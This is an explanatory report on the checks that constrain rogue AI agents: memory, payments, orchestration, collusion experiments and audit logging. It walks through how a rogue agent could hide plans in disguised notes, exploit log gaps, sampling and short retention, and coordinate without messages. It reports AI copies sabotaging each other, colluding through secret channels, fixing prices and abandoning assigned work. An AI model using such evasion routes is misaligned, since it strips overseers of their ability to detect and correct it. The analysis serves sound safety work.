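The forty agents in the earlier example needed a way to keep running after their project closed. An agent like a Dot already has permission to keep running. Somebody has paid for its computer, the customer expects it to be active at three in the morning, and each run loads whatever the last one saved. If the agent went rogue, it could continue a plan by leaving itself a note, and an engineer looking for unexplained computer use would find none.

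An agent that runs for months can also wait until its user connects a bank account, whereas one that works only when asked is limited to the access it has at the time. Waiting helps only if the agent recognizes a good opportunity, which Claude Mythos Preview did not reliably do in Anthropic's tests.

The read-only rule for Dots is a real obstacle, since a rogue Dot could not email an accomplice during its unprompted research. But it could learn who handles the user's invoices and which accounts hold money. As the forgotten bill shows, once a Dot has permission to write, it may act on what it found when it could only read.

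A rogue agent that depended on these features could also lose them instantly. OpenAI has announced an activity view where users can see what a Dot is doing and stop it, and a user can delete the Dot. To survive deletion, the agent would need a copy running somewhere else, with its own memory.

### Memories that people can read and delete

Written notes are awkward for an agent with something to hide. A note to keep forty secret jobs running would reveal the plan to anyone who opens the file. A note disguised as a reminder to renew the test environments every Monday would attract less attention, but a later instance with no other memory might take it literally. If every instance of the model already leaned toward the same plan, the notes would have to supply only the details.

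How much of an agent's memory people can read depends on the product. Anthropic's business agents keep what they learn in files that a person can open. MacStories reports that OpenAI's Computer History feature also saves the user's activity as readable text files. ChatGPT's main memory is harder to inspect. OpenAI offers a summary of it but warns that the summary may leave things out.

Some customers want readable memory for reasons that have nothing to do with rogue agents. The programmer Simon Willison preferred ChatGPT's original notes, which users could browse and delete, and objected when OpenAI introduced automatic memory. He tries a lot of silly things with these models and did not want them to affect his serious work. OpenAI still lets some users return to the notes. But it reports that the automatic system recalls relevant facts better, so a customer who cares mainly about convenience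 has a reason to choose the version that is harder to check.

Deleting a memory can be harder than reading it. Meta says users can tell Muse to forget specific things. Users can ask a Dot not to use a piece of information, but they can't delete a single memory without deleting the whole Dot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. In ordinary ChatGPT, removing a fact completely means deleting the saved memory, the conversation it came from and any copies in files or connected apps. If a rogue agent's plan were stored in several of these places, a user who deleted one copy might leave others for the agent to find.

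Someone also has to check the agent's memory. Later this year, Meta plans to offer a version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta can't read the contents. That is good for privacy, but it leaves the checking to users, who got the agent to save themselves work and may not do it.

Nobody could read or delete a memory in the weights like a line in a file, because training stores it as small changes to a vast number of parameters. Deleting an agent's notes would not remove what it had learned this way. The developer could restore an older copy of the model, but only after realizing that something was wrong, and would lose the useful learning along with the harmful. Continual learning would also make safety tests less informative, because the model in use would gradually diverge from the one that passed them.

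Customers would probably pay for continual learning if it worked, since an employee who never improves with experience is frustrating. Harvey's result suggests that written notes can provide at least some of the same benefit. As notes improve, customers will have less need for an agent that learns in a form nobody can read.

### Tools that take actions

Memory and time are of limited use to an agent that can only read. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measured how quickly agents are getting tools that do more than read. It covers 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyze it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen experts each checked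 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Stein found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite this as a change in the tools agents use, but a download doesn't mean that an agent ever used the tool. Only 36% of published tools were action tools.

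The download figures also cover only about a fifth of the packages in the study, and Stein had to assume that anyone who installed a package used every tool in it once. About 90% of package downloads were for software development and other IT work, so the rise is good evidence of what developers were trying out but weaker evidence of what a typical customer's agent does. The figures end seven months before Muse and Dots arrived.

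Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein points out that these are harder to govern than tools with one purpose. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, and a company can block it, but a browser can fetch either a file the agent needs or malware. An agent with a browser may not need a payment tool, because it can fill in the same checkout page as a person. The number of packages that could make payments still rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, by Stein's count.

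Stein explains that an agent's tendency to misbehave comes from its underlying model, but its tools determine whether that tendency does any damage. A misaligned agent that can only reason might still deceive its user, but a person would have to act on the deception.

### Paying with somebody else's card

In November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot buy things with its user's card. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains how a purchase works:

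1. The user adds a card, which they have to do only once.
2. The Dot puts together a purchase, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves it with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
4. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The purchase goes through on the token, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

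Shops also need to distinguish a customer's agent from an unwanted bot. OpenAI asks them to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. A valid signature identifies the service that sent a request, but not whether the agent is doing what its user wanted.

A rogue agent would find it hard to use this access as its own bank account. A person must approve each purchase with their face or fingerprint, and the charge goes to a cardholder who can dispute it. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the approval also creates a record of the purchase. The agent never sees the card number, and both Muse and Dots can use saved passwords without revealing them to the model. If the agent copied itself to a rented server, the copy would not have this access.

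These approvals may change. Perez reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve types of purchase in advance, so that a Dot can buy things with less supervision. BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You* reports that Mastercard described a similar scheme in 2025, with registered agents and limits that users set on amounts and categories. A spending cap limits how much an agent can waste or steal, but its commercial purpose is to make it safe for the user to stop checking. Visa's Jack Forestell expects people to approve most purchases at first, but told Ortutay and Sweet (2026) that after a thousand of them the agent might ask whether the user wants it to stop checking.

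By then the user may have stopped checking anyway. According to Techlicious, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests, and says this leads people to stop paying attention. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. But if a user properly read one request in ten, at random, an agent that slipped in five bad purchases would have a 59% chance that the user read none of them. With twenty, the chance would be 12%. Meta's answer is to ask only about sensitive actions and let previously authorized, low-risk ones proceed. This makes users more likely to read each request properly, but it depends on sorting the actions correctly.

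A cap on each agent also does little to limit what a population of agents could spend. If a fault in one model led ten million agents to waste a dollar each, they would waste $10 million in total while each stayed within its cap. Stein notes more generally that a failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it.

Banks and shops have their own reasons to keep a named person behind each payment. According to Global News, they worry about agents that overspend or buy the wrong thing, and about customers who claim they never authorized a purchase. Visa has promised spending limits, mandatory approvals and a restriction to approved merchants. A bank that may have to refund a purchase will want a good record of who agreed to it, as it does when a customer disputes a cash withdrawal. Commerce is therefore giving agents access to money, while card companies and banks are paying for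 controls that keep it hard to spend anonymously.

This protection covers only agents that pay by card. Stein also found a trend toward tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, where regulators have less oversight and a payment is harder to reverse. A rogue agent that had earned or stolen cryptocurrency would not need a person's fingerprint to spend it.

Workplace agents may get more freedom than personal ones. OpenAI is testing specialist Dots that have their own identity and credentials and handle procurement, invoices and contracts, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. Having their own identity makes it easier to trace an action to a particular agent than if it used an employee's login. But a procurement agent places orders all day, so one more order for cloud computing might not stand out.

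OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so that users can copy them into a conversation. Many websites will open an account for anyone who can click a link in a confirmation email. A rogue Dot might be able to use its address to open accounts that its user doesn't know about and therefore can't disconnect.

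## Separation between AI instances

If every Dot had an email address, one Dot could also write to another. Copies of an agent can't do this by default. They share the same skills and habits, but if one copy discovers that nobody is watching a certain server, the others don't find out. In a plan that needs many copies, like the forty agents started overnight, each copy needs some way to find out what to do and what the others have already done.

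Separation is a nuisance for customers too, because several agents can finish a large job sooner by sharing it. Companies now sell orchestration software, which splits work among instances and passes messages and results between them.

### How a team of agents works

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how its programming tool does this:

1. The user describes the job to one session, which becomes the lead.
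2. The lead starts teammates, each a separate session with its own context. A teammate receives the lead's instructions and the project's standing files, but not the lead's conversation with the user.
3. The lead writes a shared task list. Teammates claim tasks from it, and a lock on the file stops two of them from claiming the same one. A task that depends on another stays closed until the other is finished.
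4. Teammates write to each other by name. Each has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's computer.
5. A teammate that finishes sends its answer to the lead, which combines the results.

The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most jobs, because token use grows in proportion to their number and two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work.

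Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, leaves more of the organizing to the model. Willison explains in *Kimi K2.5* that the company trained the open-weight model of that name to break a task into parts that many agents can work on at once. The January 2026 version could direct up to 100 sub-agents. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the limit has been 300 since April, with more than 4,000 tool calls in a single task.

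The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, connects agents that may belong to different companies. Google announced it in April 2025 as a common language for agents built on different software and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Each agent has a card that describes what it can do. Another agent reads the card and hands over a task without a person arranging it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and since March 2026 a card can carry a cryptographic signature that proves whose it is. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations supported the protocol after a year and that some were using it in production.

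### What customers gain

Speed is the clearest benefit. Moonshot AI says its swarm finishes tasks about 4.5 times faster than one agent working in sequence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives the same figure for the earlier limit of 100 sub-agents, so tripling the limit to 300 may not have made the swarm faster. Quality improved less. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 74.9% alone and 78.4% with its swarm, according to Morph's *Kimi K2.5*.

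Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares agents working as a team with agents working independently. In the team, 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They reviewed each other's reports, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a piece of code, found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens.

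The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw found, and the independent agents used about 310,000. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the projects that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a customer who wants to find as many as possible has a reason to pay for both.

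Teams do worse when the parts of a job depend on each other. The same researchers had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. All the games were bad, but the newer models were much better at combining their work into one product.

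### Channel, ability and inclination

Copies of an AI can act together on an aim that nobody authorized only if they have a channel, the ability to coordinate, and the inclination to take part. A channel is anything that carries information from one copy to another. Coordinating includes dividing up the work and keeping it hidden. Whether orchestration removes a backstop depends on which of these three the copies lacked without it.

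Orchestration gives agents a built-in channel for communicating, but the lack of one was probably never a great obstacle. Claude Code's mailboxes are ordinary files, and any two agents that can write to the same folder could leave each other notes in it. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a channel that nobody had meant to give them.

AI instances with the same parameters can still work against each other. Anthropic's researchers asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model the researchers tried soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The copies disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing each other's programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's work.

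Newer models were much better at settling these fights peacefully. Across 120 runs per model, most fights between agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up the job their user had assigned. This was harmless, and better than sabotage, but the agents had put an agreement with each other ahead of their instructions, which a rogue group would also need to do.

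*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Customers suffer from miscoordination when agents write code that doesn't merge, and from conflict when agents sabotage each other, so developers have a commercial reason to fix both. Either failure could also ruin a rogue plan, so customers who pay for better teamwork seem to be removing two obstacles to collusion.

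Buyers have little reason to pay for agents that can communicate secretly with each other. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 probably could not pass a complex plan to other instances by hiding it in ordinary-looking text, even to helpers in the same session. That judgment was based partly on expectation rather than direct evidence, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

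### Experiments on collusion

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents were inclined to cheat by giving them the chance. One of their two games was Liar's Bar, in which four players lay cards face down and make claims about them. Only the next player may challenge a claim, and the loser of a challenge faces a rising risk of elimination. Before play, the researchers offered an agent a secret channel to one other player, telling it that the channel was unfair to the rest and that it could refuse. The channel opened only if the chosen partner also agreed.

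Ten of the twelve models accepted every time. The wording made a great difference, as these acceptance rates for the secret channel show.

| Model | Offer calls the channel unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

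Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same sensitivity to wording. An agent recruiting others to a rogue plan is unlikely to call the plan unfair, so a model's refusal of openly unfair offers gives little protection. However, an agent that accepts a neutrally worded offer of a private channel may see nothing wrong with it. Raising ethical concerns made nearly all the larger models refuse, and an operator can easily add such a warning.

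The agents that accepted used the channel. In games between small open-weight models, the rate at which partners challenged each other fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score tripled, from about 10 points to 32. They bluffed only slightly more than before, but scored more because they protected each other. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge the partner.

Deception is part of Liar's Bar, so an agent that secretly teams up with another there might not do so at work. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work, such as assigning software jobs or moving patients between hospitals. All the agents were supposed to pursue the same goal. The researchers gave two of them a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and measured whether the pair did better relative to the others than in runs without the channel.

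An increase appeared in 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce one in about half of them if the private channel had no effect. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to plan, which would help even an honest pair. In one example, the secret message was an offer to take a poster job so that the two agents wouldn't duplicate each other's work. An AI judge that read the messages found a clear increase in signs of collusion in only two models.

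When the researchers told the pair to look after its own interests, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, and the judge also saw a clear increase in collusion in 15. These results suggest that a channel matters much more when agents have a reason to misuse it. Even then, some agents planned to collude but chose actions that didn't carry out the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

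Access also mattered. In the hospital task, pairs told to harm the joint result did so more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies than when both agents ran hospital departments. Two conspiring agents with the right permissions may therefore be more dangerous than fifty without them.

These experiments tested whether agents would take an advantage over other agents, not whether they would join a plan against their developer. Joining such a plan is a bigger step, and training probably does more to discourage it.

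### Agreement without messages

Copies of a model can sometimes coordinate without communicating directly, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

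Separation therefore does little to prevent a plan so simple that every copy would think of it. If copies of a model were all inclined to do slightly worse work on safety research, they could do so without communicating. A plan that gives copies different roles, or that has to change when something goes wrong, still requires them to communicate.

Similarity can also work against the copies. When Anthropic had agents share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Rogue copies that all tried to seize the same computers at once would be easy to notice.

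### When one agent checks another

A large conspiracy among people is fragile because any member might report it. If 300 agents each had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none did would be only about 5%. But copies of one model do not decide independently. For a given wording, most of the models Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted either almost every time or almost never. If the first copy is willing to join a plan, the other 299 may be too.

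A different model in the team can break this pattern. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret channel but ended up with a partner only 30% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 found one only 23% of the time. Most of their proposed alliances failed because they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every invitation. Refusing was enough to stop an alliance in the game, but an agent in a company would also have to tell somebody about the invitation.

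The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes. Suppose a model reviewing code misses 10% of all faults, including 8% of all faults that no copy of it can detect. Adding a second copy reduces the share missed to about 8%, and further copies barely help. Adding a different model that also misses 10%, but whose misses are unrelated, reduces it to 1%. In practice, two models trained on similar data will share some blind spots, so the benefit will fall between the two.

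Copies might also judge each other's work too leniently. Anthropic tested for this by asking models to grade work they were told was their own. Sonnet 4.5 modestly favored its own work when the quality was debatable, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference. Shared blind spots may therefore be a bigger problem than favoritism, at least when nothing is at stake for the model.

Customers have a commercial reason to pay for a team of agents that run on different models, since it catches more mistakes. But a team from one supplier is more convenient. In Claude Code, teammates run on the lead agent's model unless the user or a setting specifies another. The A2A protocol makes it easier to combine agents from different suppliers, though two companies' agents may run on the same model.

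More agents can also mean more mistakes. If ten teammates each have a 95% chance of getting their part right, the chance that all ten do is 60%. Information also gets lost between them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, in which each agent held a fact that the others lacked and the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, because the agents relied on the facts they already had in common. Groups running on Mythos 5 reached about 85%, so poor communication will probably hinder a rogue group less as models improve.

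### Controls on a team's messages

A communication channel built into a product is easier to monitor than one that agents invent. When one Claude Code agent writes to another, the software labels the message as coming from another session, not from the user. One agent can't approve another's request for permission, and an agent that has been refused an action can't get around the refusal by passing the action to another agent. In the mode where agents work with fewer interruptions, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) checks every message before delivery and can block it.

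These checks have commercial value because, without them, an agent fooled by a malicious web page could mislead its whole team. They would also make it harder for a rogue agent to recruit others. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion.

The lead is also a single point of control. Only the lead can start teammates, and no other agent can take over its role. By default the whole team runs inside the lead's program, so closing that program stops every agent. But a lead that goes rogue already has a team at its disposal. Once a user has turned the feature on, Claude can start teammates without asking, and if the user has switched off permission checks for the lead, they are off for every teammate too.

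A2A has no lead agent that oversees all the others. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A exchanges as structured and observable, but when an agent at one company delegates work to an agent at another, each company may see only its own side. With an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, whoever runs the swarm decides whether to record anything. The model's learned skill at dividing work is in its parameters, so it would keep that skill without Moonshot AI's product and its controls.

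A complete record of messages helps only if somebody examines it. In February 2026, Anthropic was automatically checking a sample of its own employees' Claude Code sessions for bad behavior. For outside customers, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on users and researchers to report what they noticed.

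## Audit logs and compliance records

Many businesses monitor their AI agents themselves instead of leaving it to the developer. They keep audit logs of what the agents do and pay for software to collect and search those logs. Because customers pay for these records, logging seems to be the limit on rogue agents that markets are most likely to entrench. How much it hinders a rogue agent depends on what the log records and who reads it.

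### What goes into a log

Srikumar and Nguyen's July 2026 article on monitoring gives the example of a bank that might use an agent to sign up new clients, which involves verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. The table shows an invented entry from such an agent's log, with fields based on those that TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends.

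| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 10:42:07 |
| Agent | Onboarding agent, version 25 |
| Model | The model's name and version |
| Input | Application 88213, with a passport scan |
| Tool call | Query to a credit bureau |
| Data accessed | The applicant's credit file |
| Human approval | Not required |
| Outcome | Success |

TechTarget also recommends recording how the model reached its decision, but commercial logs often contain less than this. The common fields in Microsoft's log of Copilot activity cover the agent, the model, the files read or changed, and whether each attempt succeeded. They don't include the model's reasoning, and they identify each message by number instead of quoting it. Anthropic's exportable audit logs also leave out chat content. An investigator can get the text elsewhere only if somebody has kept it.

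Signing up one client might take a hundred steps, and a trace links their log entries. Every entry carries the same trace number and the number of the step that caused it. If the onboarding agent asks a second agent to check for fraud, the second agent's entries can carry the trace number too, so an investigator can follow the request between agents. The link breaks if the second agent's software doesn't pass the number on.

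A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can tell that an entry has changed. One way to achieve this is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so if someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the owner needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* lists 13 tools for recording what agents do and mentions a hash chain for only one of them, Agentmetry.

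### Who pays for logs

Security teams use logs to find out what happened in an attack, and auditors use them to check whether a company followed its rules. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) names finance, healthcare and law as industries that need detailed records of who accessed what.

Some customers won't use an agent without audit logs. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a person's computer, but left its activity out of the audit logs for business customers. Syracuse University kept the agent switched off for everyone, and the university's *Claude Cowork* describes the missing logs as the most critical concern. Anthropic had advised customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

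Anthropic has since closed most of that gap. Its Compliance API lets a customer's software fetch records of how people use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, these records now include the prompts, responses and tool calls from each Cowork session, with the user's verified identity and the time of each message. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* shows that dozens of companies have built products on the API. Some archive conversations for firms that must follow American securities rules.

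Managers also want to know what agents cost. Microsoft promotes Agent 365's records as a way to see and control everything a company spends on AI. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced spending limits together with more detailed activity data. A company therefore has a reason to record its agents' activity even if nobody worries about rogue agents. The records may still help catch them, because forty agents running in secret would use tokens that somebody has to pay for.

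### Record-keeping laws

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and monitor how it runs. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

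The Act separates providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, and the law firm Taylor Wessing lists it among providers' duties.

None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The start date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists automatic logging among the delayed duties.

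Many agents will fall outside the rules even then. An onboarding agent that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but an agent that writes software or manages someone's calendar usually doesn't. A compliant system's logs might still lack what an investigator needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what.

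American brokers already have stricter duties. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep certain records for six years, easily accessible for the first two, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (2012). According to FINRA (2022), the body that oversees American brokers, those that kept these records electronically used to need write-once storage, which nobody can alter or erase, but can now use a system with a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion instead.

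Rule 17a-4 applies to a firm's business records and doesn't require a log of everything an agent does. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that strong logging is becoming a baseline expectation, although the formal rules haven't changed.

### Microsoft's register of agents

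A log is little help in finding an agent that never writes to it, so companies also want a list of their agents. Microsoft's documentation describes the registry in Agent 365 as a complete inventory. It includes agents that employees build with Microsoft's tools, agents that administrators register, and "shadow agents" that the software discovers on the company's systems. An agent that acts autonomously on a user's behalf can have its own identity, and an administrator must approve the agent before it appears in the registry.

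An administrator would see the forty agents from the earlier example if they registered, and the software might discover them as shadow agents if they didn't. But the software can discover agents only in the places it searches, and an agent can be in the registry without sending any record of its work. Workflow agents, one type of agent in Microsoft's agent-building service Foundry, are an example. Other Foundry agents send activity data to Agent 365 only after the company has a license and an administrator has accepted the terms, and the company can still opt out.

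### Catching a rogue onboarding agent

Suppose the bank's onboarding agent goes rogue and opens accounts for people who don't exist, so that other rogue agents have somewhere to keep money. It opens two a day, among 2,000 for real clients. The log can help stop this only if it is complete, it is out of the agent's reach, someone reads it in time, and it gets to someone who can act. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

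A log can record every step an agent takes and still look normal. If the agent submits a forged passport scan and the identity check passes, the entry records a success. To find the forgery, an investigator would need the scan itself as well as its reference number.

Logs can also omit whole actions. Until Microsoft fixed a flaw in August 2025, people could use Microsoft 365 Copilot to read files without leaving an entry in the audit log, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Microsoft reportedly chose not to tell its customers. Asböck's tests in *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) found that the logs recorded an administrator blocking some agents, but not changes to Microsoft's prebuilt agents or to agents in SharePoint, its document-sharing service. When the newer records for Claude Code and Cowork launched, they also left out sessions that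 customers ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

There is no sign that an agent caused any of these gaps, but a rogue agent that learned of one could use it to hide its work.

The agent can't edit the log if separate software writes the entries to storage that the agent has no password for. An agent with an administrator's powers is more dangerous, because Microsoft lets administrators turn off audit logging for a whole organization or stop it from keeping the text of conversations. An onboarding agent doesn't need such powers, but an agent that manages the bank's computer systems might. Even an agent that can't edit the log influences what goes into it. The onboarding agent could give a plausible but false reason for approving each fake client, and write-once storage would preserve those reasons.

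Somebody also has to notice the fake accounts before other agents use them. If a monitoring program flagged 90% of fake applications and 2% of real ones, it would produce about 42 alerts a day, fewer than two of them for fake applications. Reviewing the alerts at half an hour each would take three people all day. With 22 false alarms for every real one, the reviewers might stop checking carefully.

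If the bank finds out late, the log may already be gone. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit logs for 180 days by default. Anthropic's interface returns only the last 30 days for Cowork sessions on users' own computers. An agent could open accounts in January that nobody uses until September. By then, the bank would probably still have its client files but might have lost the record of how the agent approved the accounts.

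Even a reviewer who spots a fake client in time may only be able to freeze the account. Another department might have to stop the agent, and the bank can't check whether copies of the same model are doing this at other banks. The EU AI Act will help with that by requiring a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. The European Commission's text lets banks meet the related duty to monitor the system by following existing rules on internal governance. The European Banking Authority thinks the old and new duties complement each other, according to the law firm Linklaters.

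### The cost of watching agents at scale

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies don't yet have the infrastructure to monitor all the agents they are deploying. They describe three problems: logs are expensive to keep and process, different companies hold different parts of the record, and reviewers get more alerts than they can handle.

By a rough estimate, the bank would spend much more on reading its logs than on storing them. If each application takes 100 steps and the log keeps every call to the model in full, including the repeated history, each client adds about five million tokens, or 20 megabytes. At 2,000 clients a day, the logs would grow by about 15 terabytes a year. Storing a year's logs would cost about $300 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte a month. If a model read only the new text in each call, it would still process 200 million tokens a day. That would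 cost $6,000 a month at an assumed dollar per million tokens, not including what the bank paid people to review the alerts.

Better methods can reduce the cost of reading records. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the classifiers that Anthropic uses to check a model's output for policy violations, which once added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic now runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what looks suspicious, which has cut the extra cost to about 1%. This works only if the cheap check flags the suspicious output, and a careful rogue agent would try to make its output look ordinary.

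Money alone won't bring together records that are split between companies. The bank has its client files, the credit bureau has a record of the queries it received, and the model's provider may have the prompts. A shared format for traces would make these records easier to combine. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend one that shows which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. But the companies would still have to agree to share their records, some of which contain private information about clients.

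More staff could review the alerts, but the work is tiring and requires expertise. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of people who work in security operations centers experience burnout. A reviewer at the bank would also need to know enough about onboarding to tell a reasonable decision from a discriminatory one.

They advise monitoring risky deployments closely and others more lightly, and recording only some steps. They point out that network security teams record only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for attacks that produce huge amounts of traffic, but a rogue agent may need only a few actions. If its plan took 50 actions and the log kept one action in a thousand at random, the chance that the log included any of the 50 would be about 5%.

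It makes more sense to choose what to monitor by risk, although the risk an agent poses to the company can differ from how useful it would be to a rogue agent. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that checks loan applications with one that summarizes meetings. The meeting agent seems harmless, but it may hear about the company's security plans before most employees do.

### Protecting the buyer and protecting outsiders

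A bank has good reason to look for fake clients because it could be fined for accepting them. But if the onboarding agent used the bank's computers at night to attack a hospital, the bank might have no reason to look for signs of the attack, or to pay for the extra records that would show them.

The products on Anthropic's list show what buyers want. Many of them scan for confidential data that employees share with Claude, or for attempts by outsiders to manipulate it. Capsule Security's product is described as including "rogue-agent detection", so there is some demand for that too. Microsoft's common log fields include warnings that someone has tried to get around the model's safety rules and that a file contained planted instructions, but no warning that an agent is deceiving its own user.

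Buyers and outsiders may also disagree about how long to keep records. Old logs cost money to store, can leak and may become evidence against the company in court. Outsiders would benefit if companies kept full-text records for longer, because a rogue agent's plan might take months to discover.

### How hard it would be to stop logging

Governments can require logging by law, but they can also relax those laws. The EU has postponed its logging duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months. The US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, asked the SEC in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025) to narrow the range of electronic messages that firms must keep. The request followed cases that led to more than $2.2 billion in penalties, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. The law firm Gibson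 Dunn thought the SEC's chair and two other commissioners might be receptive.

Demand from buyers has so far been steadier. Anthropic extended its records to Cowork well before the EU's logging duties apply, and Syracuse University's refusal shows that Anthropic could have lost customers by waiting. A customer that has promised its clients or insurer that it keeps such records can't easily accept an agent that doesn't produce them.

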